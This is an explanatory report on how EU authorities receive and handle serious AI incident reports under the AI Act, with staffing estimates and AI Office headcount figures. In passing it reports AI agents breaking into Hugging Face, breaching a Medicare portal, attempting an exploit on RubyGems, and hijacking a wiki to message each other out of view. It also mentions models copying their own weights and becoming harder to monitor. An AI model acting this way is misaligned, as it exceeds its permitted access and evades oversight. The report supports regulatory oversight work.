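# Staffing and technical expertise of the EU authorities that handle serious AI incident reports

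## Which authority receives a serious incident report

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. As an EU regulation, it binds companies in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to pass it. It also covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, under Article 2 as shown in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. The Act requires companies to tell a public authority about serious incidents, such as when their AI product contributes to a death or to unlawful discrimination. Officials there must assess the report and decide, often within days, whether to act. Whether Europe has enough officials with the right skills to do this depends first on which authorities receive the reports.

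Most reports will go to either a market surveillance authority or the AI Office. Market surveillance authorities are national bodies that check products on the market, including toys, lifts and now AI, and can order companies to correct or withdraw them. The AI Office is a directorate of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has no legal existence of its own. The Act's definitions, online as the European Commission's *Article 3*, treat every mention of the AI Office as a mention of the Commission.

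Which authority receives a report depends mainly on what the company makes. A high-risk AI system is one used in an area or product that the Act lists as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as CV-sorting software for recruitment and tools that score exams or decide who gets a loan. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The most advanced of these are systemic-risk models, and their makers have extra duties. Under the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a system or model and markets it under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as an employer with a CV-sorting tool.

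### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), an event counts as a serious incident when an AI system malfunctions, or something else goes wrong with it, and one of four kinds of harm results, whether "directly or indirectly":

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
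- serious harm to property or to the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad. If a diagnostic tool misses a tumour and a doctor relies on the result, the incident can still qualify even though the harm comes through the doctor's decision. The infrastructure item requires irreversible disruption, so a blackout that engineers fully reverse the same afternoon may not qualify. The fundamental rights item requires no physical damage. It covers discrimination by software, for instance, which may go unnoticed for months and takes some legal analysis to recognise.

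The definition refers to incidents involving an AI *system*, meaning a working product, but the Act also requires the makers of AI *models* to report serious incidents. A model maker therefore has to trace harm through products that other companies may have built. It is also doubtful whether the definition covers something alarming that happens to a model before anyone suffers one of the listed harms.

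### High-risk AI systems: the country where the incident happened

Article 73 governs reports on high-risk AI systems. In the version in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report to the market surveillance authorities of the member states where the incident occurred, regardless of where the provider is based. A Finnish provider whose product injures someone in Portugal reports to the Portuguese authorities, and if the same incident occurs in several countries, it reports to the authorities in each.

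The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so no later than 15 days after it (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A widespread infringement is broadly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several countries, such as the same unlawful practice by the same company in at least three member states at once. A provider that lacks some of the facts may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

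The provider also investigates the incident, assesses the risk and takes corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could interfere with a later inquiry into the causes.

Within seven days of receiving the report, the national authority must take "appropriate measures" under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, the general law on checking products. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it must also inform the national bodies that protect them, such as an equality body. It must notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, whether or not it has acted, but it continues to handle the case itself.

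If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of a system in one of the listed high-risk areas, the AI Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices, and each member state chooses which authority receives those reports. For AI that the EU's own institutions use, the European Data Protection Supervisor replaces the national authority.

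### Systemic-risk models: the AI Office

Article 55 is much shorter. Under paragraph 1(c), as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces it in the nonprofit's online copy of the Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model must keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office. It must do so "without undue delay". It must also report to national competent authorities "as appropriate", a phrase that the article leaves undefined. (National competent authorities include the market surveillance authorities.)

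The article contains no number of days. Those come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that model providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, sets deadlines that resemble those of Article 73 without matching them:

| Harm | High-risk AI systems (Article 73) | Systemic-risk models (Code of Practice) |
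|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

These limits apply only to companies that have signed the Code, and the Code allows for "exceptional circumstances". A provider that hasn't signed must still report without undue delay and show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

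Under the Code, the reporting period also starts at a different moment, when the provider learns that its *model* was involved. This can be long after the harm, which usually happens in someone else's product. Signatories therefore commit to looking for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and to telling users and the companies that build on their models how to report them.

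The first report under the Code covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the available material on the model's role. It also describes the provider's response and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. A root cause analysis can follow. The provider updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

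The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches covers cyberattacks and the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), including cases in which a model copies out its own weights. Article 3(49) of the Act does not list these breaches among its harms, although the Code adopts the Act's definitions wherever they exist. A theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone is therefore subject to the Code's deadline but arguably outside the legal duty to report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that providers had to report the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that similar events in future may fall outside the duty.

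Article 55 also differs from Article 73 in setting no deadline for the authority, here the AI Office, to respond to a report on a model. The Code's reporting commitment doesn't set one either, because it binds only the companies.

### What the AI Omnibus moved to Brussels

The AI Omnibus, whose official short title is the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this division of work by amending the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. The original Act already let the AI Office supervise an AI system whose provider had also made the underlying general-purpose model. The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office the only supervisor of such systems and adds other systems to those it supervises.

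According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office now has exclusive competence over two groups of AI systems. The first consists of systems whose developer, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The second consists of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act, such as a major social network, regardless of who made the model.

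Several exceptions to the same-company rule leave supervision with national authorities, as Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The exceptions cover AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices; high-risk systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice; and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide.

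A new paragraph, 75(1a), also requires providers of high-risk AI systems in the AI Office's remit to report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of the national authority. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* tells companies to prepare for this change. Most of Article 73 carries over "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary adjustments), including the paragraph with the seven-day limit, so for these systems the AI Office has the same deadline as a national authority.

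Under Article 73, the first authority to learn of an incident is the one in the country where people were harmed. Under Article 75(1a), the AI Office learns of it first. The Office must then promptly pass the relevant information to one national authority, that of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred.

National authorities that suspect a breach by one of these systems can ask the AI Office to investigate, and it has up to four months to tell them whether it will. If it does, Articles 75a and 75c allow its officials to enter and seal business premises, copy records and question staff, and allow the AI Office to impose fines (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

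Under Article 75, a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the general-purpose model inside can also ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The AI Office has up to 30 days to supply it, but the authority has seven days after the first report to take measures. If the case depends on how the model behaves, the authority may have to act three weeks or more before it gets the information it needs.

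### Which duties bind in December 2026

The AI Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products under safety law. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers justified the postponement by saying that late technical standards and the "delayed establishment" of supervisory structures in the member states had made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

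The postponement's effect on incident reports is not obvious, because the AI Omnibus left Article 73 unchanged. Article 73 is in Chapter IX of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the same starting date. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* shows that the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Someone who read only Article 73 would therefore conclude that the duty to report already applies.

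Providers almost certainly do not have to report serious incidents under Article 73 until the postponed rules on high-risk AI systems apply. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the first of the postponed sections. Article 111(2) supports the same conclusion. If a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to its provider only if the design changes significantly after that date. Every high-risk system on sale in December 2026 is in that position. The conclusion is not explicit in either article, so a court could in theory disagree, but it is consistent with the European Commission's own account. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's announcement of 3 August, listed the rules for general-purpose models, the transparency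 duties and the bans on certain practices as now enforceable, but did not list the rules for high-risk systems.

Reports to the AI Office under Article 75(1a) are also delayed, since they too concern high-risk AI systems. Under Article 111(2), a hiring tool that went on sale in 2026 and never changes significantly can stay outside Article 73 well after December 2027. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

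Article 55 is the reporting duty that currently applies. It took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, under a transitional rule that the AI Omnibus did not change. So in December 2026 the AI Office already needs people who can handle incident reports, while national authorities have about a year before mandatory reports on high-risk AI systems can start arriving.

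Article 73 required the Commission to publish guidance on serious incident reports by 2 August 2025, but the Commission missed that deadline. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September, which was open for public comment until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. As of early December 2026, only the draft is confirmed to exist, so companies should treat its contents as provisional.

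The European Commission's (2025) draft covers only high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes reports on systemic-risk models. It also addresses some questions that Article 73 leaves open. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) covers two of them: when a deployer must report in the provider's place, for which the draft uses a 24-hour limit, and which country counts when the location of the incident is unknown. The Commission has also tried to reassure companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* whether that will hold in practice.

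### One hiring tool, two files

A hypothetical case shows how the reporting routes fit together. In January 2028, a German company starts selling software that ranks job applicants. The software runs on a systemic-risk model from an American company whose legal representative in the EU is in Ireland. A Spanish supermarket chain uses the software. On 1 March, the chain and the German company both discover that the software has been ranking women lower if they took maternity leave, in breach of EU equality law.

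The German company is the provider of a high-risk AI system. The harm is a breach of fundamental rights law in one country, so the company has until 16 March to report to the Spanish market surveillance authority, which handles the case. If the report arrives on the last day, the authority must take appropriate measures by 23 March. It also informs the Spanish equality body and notifies the Commission. If the tool had done the same thing to applicants in Spain, France and Italy at once, the company would probably have had two days to report, and the authority in each country would have opened its own case.

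The American company must also report the incident if its model contributed to the discrimination. If it learns of this on 10 April, then as a signatory of the Code it must report to the AI Office by 25 April, and the AI Office will hold a second file on the same events. By then, the Spanish authority may want to know whether the bias came from the model or from the German company's changes to it. It can ask the AI Office to obtain this information, but may wait until late May for the answer. If the model were a general-purpose one without systemic risk, Article 55 would not apply and there would be no second file.

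If the American company sells the hiring tool itself, it provides both the system and the model. Hiring is not among the exceptions, so the AI Office alone is competent. The company sends it both reports, one on the system under Article 75(1a) and one on the model under Article 55. The AI Office passes the relevant information to the Irish authority, because the company's representative is in Ireland. Article 75(1a) does not require the AI Office to send it to the Spanish authority too, although every rejected applicant was in Spain. The AI Office would also take over if the German company's tool were part of a very large online platform, such as a professional network with a job board.

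If the original case had happened earlier, in December 2026, the German company would not have to report it to anyone under the AI Act. Only the American company would have to file a report, which would go to the AI Office and cover its model. The Spanish authority might learn of the discrimination from a complaint or a newspaper, or from the American company if it judged a national report "appropriate".

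## What staff must do with a report, and how many people that takes

People with different training would have to work on each of the two files in the hiring-tool example before anyone could decide what to do. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment call from July, describes the technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals the AI Office wants for enforcement. Most would join either the AI safety unit, which evaluates advanced models and their risks, or the regulation and compliance unit, which handles the legal side of applying the Act. Technology specialists and legal officers would investigate possible breaches together in case teams, while operations specialists and paralegals would manage the files, correspondence and deadlines.

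The call's task lists don't include incident reports by name, so matching the four profiles to the steps of handling a report takes some inference. A national authority has to go through much the same steps, though its reports will concern products such as hiring software.

### Logging and triage

Someone first registers the report, records when it arrived, opens a case file and works out which deadlines apply. The Commission's draft template for high-risk AI systems has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system, according to the law firm OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. An official then triages the report, deciding whether it needs a technologist today, can wait a week or belongs with another authority.

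In the July call, operations specialists triage incoming messages and flag inconsistencies and missed deadlines, and paralegals manage the case files. A separate European Commission (2026) call for administrative staff adds registration, archiving and the upkeep of internal databases.

Receiving reports is mostly clerical work, but mistakes here use up time that the later steps need. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company waited a month before emailing a general public inbox. If a European company emailed a national authority's general inbox and nobody opened the message for five days, the authority would lose most of its seven days for taking measures.

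The log can also become evidence of whether a provider reported "without undue delay", which depends on when the provider first knew of the incident and when it sent its report. An authority that records either date carelessly weakens its case. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for programmers and used it to pass messages to each other. OpenAI reported the incident, but a Commission spokesperson would not disclose when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

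Staff who triage reports need enough technical knowledge to recognise a serious incident even when it is described blandly. They also need to compare each report with earlier ones. The European Commission's draft guidance puts the early detection of harmful patterns first among the purposes of reporting. For example, a hiring tool that marks down mothers may be one company's mistake, but if three tools built on the same model do it, that suggests a fault in the model. Staff will see this pattern only if they have sorted earlier reports into consistent categories that colleagues can search.

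### Checking the event against the definition

A legal officer then decides whether the event is a serious incident, usually with a technologist's help. This is difficult because many terms in Article 3(49) are vague or not defined in the Act, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Herbosch thinks it did, but Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the break-in, because the attack caused none of the listed harms. They add that the Commission's guidance interprets serious incidents to include cybersecurity breaches, but isn't binding. A legal officer at the AI Office would have to choose a reading without knowing whether a court would accept it.

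Staff must also work out whether the Act applies to the model. The legal news service MLex (2026) describes an exemption for research, testing and development before an AI system or model reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test environment into real systems. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has attributed the Hugging Face break-in chiefly to an internal research model that it never released. Lawyers can't determine alone whether the Act applies, because someone has to establish which model acted and how it relates to the models OpenAI sells.

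An authority that reads the definition too narrowly closes cases it should have pursued. Too broad a reading leads it to spend weeks on a case, and it may then lose a challenge to the legal basis. Even an event outside the definition can matter, because makers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce the risks of their models. An incident that nobody had to report may be good evidence that a company has failed to do so.

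### Questioning the provider

First reports often lack detail, partly because companies have to send them before they know what happened. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient. According to The Next Web, the Commission's spokesperson warned companies after the wiki report that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

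The AI Office can then request information and documents, and can get access to a model to evaluate it, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

Staff need technical knowledge to ask questions that a company can't answer with a generality. If an official asks only whether the agents had internet access, the company can answer yes or no and in effect choose which facts the authority sees. A security specialist will ask for the network logs, the list of tools the agents could use and the times at which they used each password. A lawyer then has to word the request so that the company must answer it in full, because the authority can also fine a company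 for giving incomplete information. The company may be able to ignore a request written without a lawyer.

Staff also need to act quickly, because companies routinely delete old logs. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that reporting rules specify which data developers must preserve.

Companies' replies also take time to read. In the autumn, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Officials were still assessing the replies on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

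### Finding the cause

The provider investigates first and sends its explanation to the authority. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation. The provider's explanation may therefore be the only one available unless the authority's own staff test it.

In the hiring-tool case, a technologist could take a few hundred CVs, make a copy of each that differs only in mentioning maternity leave, and run both sets through the product, then through the underlying model without the German company's software. If the CVs that mention maternity leave rank lower in both tests, the model is probably at fault, but if they rank lower only in the product, the German company probably introduced the problem. An authority that skips the second test might order the German company to repair its software while other hiring tools built on the model went on discriminating.

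Investigating a break-in takes different skills. Staff have to reconstruct what the agents did, minute by minute, from server logs, and find out which safeguard failed. The accounts they receive may conflict, and a lawyer can't tell from the statements alone which is right. Independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI answered that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

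The July call reflects this variety by listing ten kinds of technology specialist. They include security specialists, safety specialists who evaluate models and try to get round their safeguards, infrastructure specialists who know the chips and data centres, and "sociotechnical" specialists who run experiments and surveys on effects on society. The same person is unlikely to be able to design the CV test and read the server logs, so a count of "technologists" is a poor guide to which incidents an authority can analyse.

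### Legal assessment

Once staff know roughly what happened, a legal officer assesses whether the provider broke the law. A provider can meet all its obligations and still have an incident, so the incident alone does not prove a breach. A provider can also break the law by reporting late, even if the incident turns out to be minor.

The European Commission wants legal officers who have worked for at least two or three years, depending on their degree, in EU digital, competition or product safety law, with hands-on experience of audits, investigations or compliance checks. Its separate call for a legal officer in the regulation and compliance unit, *Make a Difference* (2026), includes advice on both "procedural and substantive issues". Procedurally, an authority must let the company see and respond to its objections before imposing a fine, and it must be able to show how it reached its findings.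 If it gets this wrong, a court can annul the decision even when the technical analysis is correct.

Some incidents need a lawyer with a particular specialty. For the hiring tool, the central question is whether ranking women lower after maternity leave breaches equality law, and a product safety specialist may never have handled such a case.

### Corrective measures and follow-up

The authority can accept the provider's own repair, demand a better one or, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw the product or model. It needs a technologist to judge whether the repair removes the cause and a lawyer to judge whether the measure is proportionate to the harm. For example, a company might stop its hiring tool from reading the words "maternity leave", but the tool could still penalise the resulting gap in employment. Someone has to repeat the CV test to check whether it does.

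Follow-up is the easiest step to neglect, because by then newer cases are waiting. Staff have to read the provider's updates, notice when one is missing and check whether the company did what it promised. In the July call, this work falls largely to operations specialists. Without them, an authority may close a case without checking that the promised fix was made. GovAI recommends requiring developers to produce plans to fix failures and having someone verify the result. It also notes that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry, so other companies may repeat a mistake that the authority has already seen.

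### How many people this takes

A simple formula gives a first idea of the staff required:

staff needed = (reports per year × hours per report) ÷ working hours per employee

Some reports take far more work than others, so it helps to apply the formula separately to three levels of work. Triage covers logging and sorting. An assessment adds the check against the definition, a first round of questions and a preliminary technical and legal view. A full inquiry covers every step through the end of the follow-up. The result is in full-time equivalents, each equal to one full-time employee's working time.

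All the inputs in this example are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works, not estimates of any authority's workload. Each employee has 1,600 working hours a year after holidays, sickness and training.

| Level of work | Cases per year | Hours per case | Total hours | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 100 | 8 | 800 | 0.5 |
| Assessment | 20 | 120 | 2,400 | 1.5 |
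| Full inquiry | 3 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 3.75 |
| Total | | | 9,200 | 5.75 |

Three inquiries account for about 65% of the hours. Doubling them to six would raise the total to 15,200 hours, or 9.5 full-time equivalents, while doubling the number of triages would raise it to only 6.25 full-time equivalents. One inquiry takes as many hours as 250 triages, so the number of reports that turn into inquiries matters more to an authority's staffing forecast than the number that arrive. The number of inquiries is small and hard to predict, and each additional one requires another 1.25 people for a year.

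An estimate of 2,000 hours, or five people working full time for ten weeks, seems reasonable. The agents on the German wiki left about 18,000 messages. Just reading them, at one minute each, would take 300 hours, two and a half times the allowance for an entire assessment. Software could save much of this time by sorting the messages first, but someone would still have to check the sorting before relying on it as evidence. The remaining hours would go to interviews, tests, drafting, the company's right to respond and months of follow-up. A simple inquiry could take far less time, and one that ends in court could take far more.

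The total of 5.75 is also an annual average, and incidents don't occur evenly over the year. Suppose all three inquiries fall in the same six months, while the other work stays steady. Each employee has 800 hours in that period, so the inquiries need 7.5 people. The other work needs two, which brings the total to 9.5 people for those six months and two for the rest of the year. The average is still 5.75, but a team of that size would be almost four people short during the inquiries.

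Legal deadlines cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. A 120-hour assessment takes one person three weeks. A national authority that must take measures within seven days would need three people working on nothing else, or it would have to act on a partial assessment.

The formula also treats all hours as interchangeable. If each inquiry includes 600 hours of work that only a security specialist can do, three inquiries require 1,800 specialist hours, and one person has 1,600. A team with one security specialist would therefore fall behind even if its total headcount were sufficient, and if that person resigned, the technical work would stop until the authority found a replacement. Two people in each of the four profiles in the July call would provide basic cover for absences, but that makes eight people, which is more than 5.75 and still wouldn't cover all ten kinds of technologist.

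Nor do the 9,200 hours include management, routine evaluations of models, guidance for companies or the other enforcement work that the same staff do.

### How many reports arrive

No official total of the incident reports that the AI Office has received appears to be public as of early December 2026. Press coverage identifies only a few cases, all from OpenAI. The company notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in. It probably also reported the German wiki incident, though accounts differ. A Commission spokesman told reporters in early September, "We have indeed received an incident report", according to an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), and The Next Web also describes the Commission as confirming the report. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident, but this was a passing remark in an article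 about another case and is weaker evidence than the spokesman's quoted words.

OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems by that date, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Counting reports would therefore miss some of the staff's work. Independent researchers, not the company, revealed both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents, and officials have to ask questions about such cases even if the company never files a report. The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, which suggests it did not think the reports it had received covered them all.

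Only one or two reports are known, far fewer than the 100 in the example. But companies don't yet have to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems, which include many more products and providers than the few systemic-risk models do.

The 8, 120 and 2,000 hours in the example will remain guesses until an authority publishes records of the hours its officials spend on each AI incident report, or on something similar, with routine cases separated from full investigations. The nearest established comparison in EU law is the duty to notify data protection authorities of personal data breaches, generally within 72 hours. It would be a poor guide to these hours because many breaches are small and familiar, such as an email to the wrong person, and an official can close them quickly. Dividing a data protection authority's headcount by its number of notifications would not help much either,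 since the same staff also handle complaints and investigations.

The number of future reports also depends on where lawmakers set the reporting threshold. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count as incidents both events that caused harm and events that could have. GovAI wants companies to be required to report such near misses, while the software industry association BSA (2025) wants reporting limited to serious harms. If a lower threshold meant 1,000 reports a year and all the additional ones ended at triage, the team in the example would grow from 5.75 to 10.25 full-time equivalents. If one report in five still went on to an assessment, the team would need 23.75, even with no more than three full inquiries.

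## Headcount and budget of the AI Office

The AI Office had 145 staff at the end of July 2026, days before it could start using its enforcement powers over makers of general-purpose AI models. Of these, 72 worked in the two units that would handle an incident report, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) attributes these figures to a Commission official. The rest worked in four units whose subjects include robotics, health care and innovation policy, according to *The European AI Office*, a page on the EU's open data portal.

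### Growth since 2024

According to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), the Commission promised 80 additional staff to implement the AI Act when the EU institutions reached political agreement on it in December 2023. Axel Voss is a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act and has campaigned for a larger AI Office. By early 2024 the plan was for about 100 people in total, but the office was still short of that number at the end of the year.

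Later figures come from the EU's data portal, the AI news site Transformer (*Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*), and the Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave one of these figures in a written reply to a member of Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

| Date | Staff in post | Source |
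|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | around 85 | Voss |
| Mid-2025 | more than 100 | data.europa.eu |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | Transformer |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | Pisonero Hernández |
| End of July 2026 | 145 | Soares |

The office grew by about 60 people in 19 months. In autumn 2025, it planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. Seven months after that deadline, it was still about 15 people short of that total.

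The 35 were planned recruits, though, and the net increase of 20 is hires minus departures. The office may have hired more than 20 people and lost some existing staff. Transformer found at least two employees who had moved to the UK's AI Security Institute during 2025.

### Who could work on an incident

The enforcement side has grown faster than the rest of the office. Voss counted about 30 people working specifically on implementing the AI Act in December 2024. If that group roughly matches the two units that had 72 people in July 2026, those units account for around 40 of the office's 60 additional staff. The match is uncertain because Voss counted people by task and the Commission official counted them by unit.

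Published figures for the AI safety unit alone range from 36 to "over 40". Virkkunen gave the figure of "over 40" in a reply in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 on 28 July, and the Commission official said 38 two days later. On 1 August, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the safety and compliance units at 71 combined, which leaves 37 for safety if the compliance unit still had 34. The New York Times reported about 40 in late September, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

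Some of this variation may come from people joining and leaving, but the unit is unlikely to have lost several people in the weeks after Virkkunen's reply and regained them by September. More likely, the counts differ in whether they include people such as trainees, experts on loan from national governments or recruits who have not yet started. None of the published figures comes with a definition that would settle this. The official's figure of 38 is the most useful for July because the same source also gives figures for the compliance unit and the whole office.

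AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article, wrongly treats 36 as the number of officials enforcing the Act at European level, because that figure leaves out the compliance unit.

Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the nonprofit SaferAI, gave Soares a similar number, saying that "only about 35 people work on enforcement". Touzet may have meant the staff of one of the two units, or the people across both who work on enforcement, in which case about half of the 72 do something else.

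That is plausible, because both units have plenty of other work. According to the European Commission's July recruitment call, their staff also build tests for models, follow the AI market and contribute to guidelines and technical standards. The whole office has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer. The figure of 72 is therefore an upper limit on how many people in the two units could work on incidents, and there appears to be no public count of how many do.

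In the worked example, 100 reports and three full inquiries a year would require an average of 5.75 full-time equivalents, which is 8% of a group of 72 people or 16% of a group of 35. The peak of 9.5 people is 27% of the smaller group. Either group could in principle do this work, but only if it included the right specialists and took people off other work.

### The 53 posts and the 38 posts

In November 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the office planned to hire another 53 people to help centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can test AI products before selling them. By the summer of 2026, officials and journalists were talking about 38 additional staff. The Commission had asked for 38 from the start, so the lower figure does not reflect a cut of 15 posts.

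The Commission estimated that the AI Office's new tasks would require 53 full-time equivalent staff. It planned to move 15 of them from other work and recruit the remaining 38. These figures come from the financial statement attached to the Commission's November 2025 proposal for the AI Omnibus, which the Council of the EU has published.

| Where the staff would come from | Full-time equivalents | Intended work |
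|---|---|---|
| Contract agents already in the office | 5 | Legal and procedural side of enforcement |
| Officials already in the office | 5 | New tasks, not specified further |
| Contract agents already in the office | 3 | The EU-level sandbox, from 2028 |
| IT and administrative staff already in the office | 2 | IT tools, including case handling |
| New external staff | 38 | New enforcement tasks |
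| Total | 53 | |

Only the 38 would increase the office's headcount, from 145 in July 2026 to 183. The other 15 already had jobs, and the Commission acknowledged that its staff were "fully allocated" to implementing the Act, so their existing work would have to be postponed or passed to colleagues.

The two IT and administrative staff may matter more to incident reports than their number suggests. Their task is to extend software for handling cases and exchanging information with national authorities. Most of this software was still in development or not yet launched in November 2025. Without it, officials would have to compare reports and track deadlines by hand.

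The Commission included "dealing with serious incidents" among the new tasks. The same people would also obtain documentation and source code, supervise tests in real-world conditions, answer complaints, assess some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale, and impose penalties. According to the Commission's financial statement, the existing staff were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision", so the office would need new people to take on the additional AI systems.

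The estimate is for a slightly different version of the AI Omnibus from the one lawmakers adopted. The final version has more exceptions that leave systems with national authorities, which probably lowers the AI Office's need for staff somewhat.

The recruitment is also later than planned. The financial statement included money for 48 external staff (the 38 new ones and ten redeployed) for six months of 2026. At the end of July 2026, the Commission official told Soares that hiring the 38 was still a proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The delay does little harm to the handling of incident reports on high-risk AI systems, because companies do not have to file them until December 2027 at the earliest. But the AI Office already supervises the systems that the AI Omnibus assigned to it, and the bans and transparency duties for those systems apply now.

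In its recruitment call, the European Commission invited applications until 8 September for about 40 jobs during 2027, and reserved the right to postpone or stop recruitment if the money did not come through. The new staff could therefore hardly have been at work in July. This contradicts the Associated Press story *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026), in which McNeil wrote on 31 July that the EU had "rolled out a new team" and was expanding the AI Office with 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies.

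The "about 40" jobs in the call are probably the same 38 posts, rounded up, since both are for external staff to enforce the Act. The AI safety unit also had 38 people in July, but they were already in post, while the 38 additional staff were still a request.

### What the posts cost and who pays

The AI Office has €46.5 million in funding, according to a figure from the think tank Center for Future Generations, reported by Transformer. Transformer compares this with the UK institute's starting budget, so it is not necessarily an annual budget. According to data.europa.eu, the Commission also invests over €1 billion a year in AI research, development and innovation, but that money does not pay for supervision.

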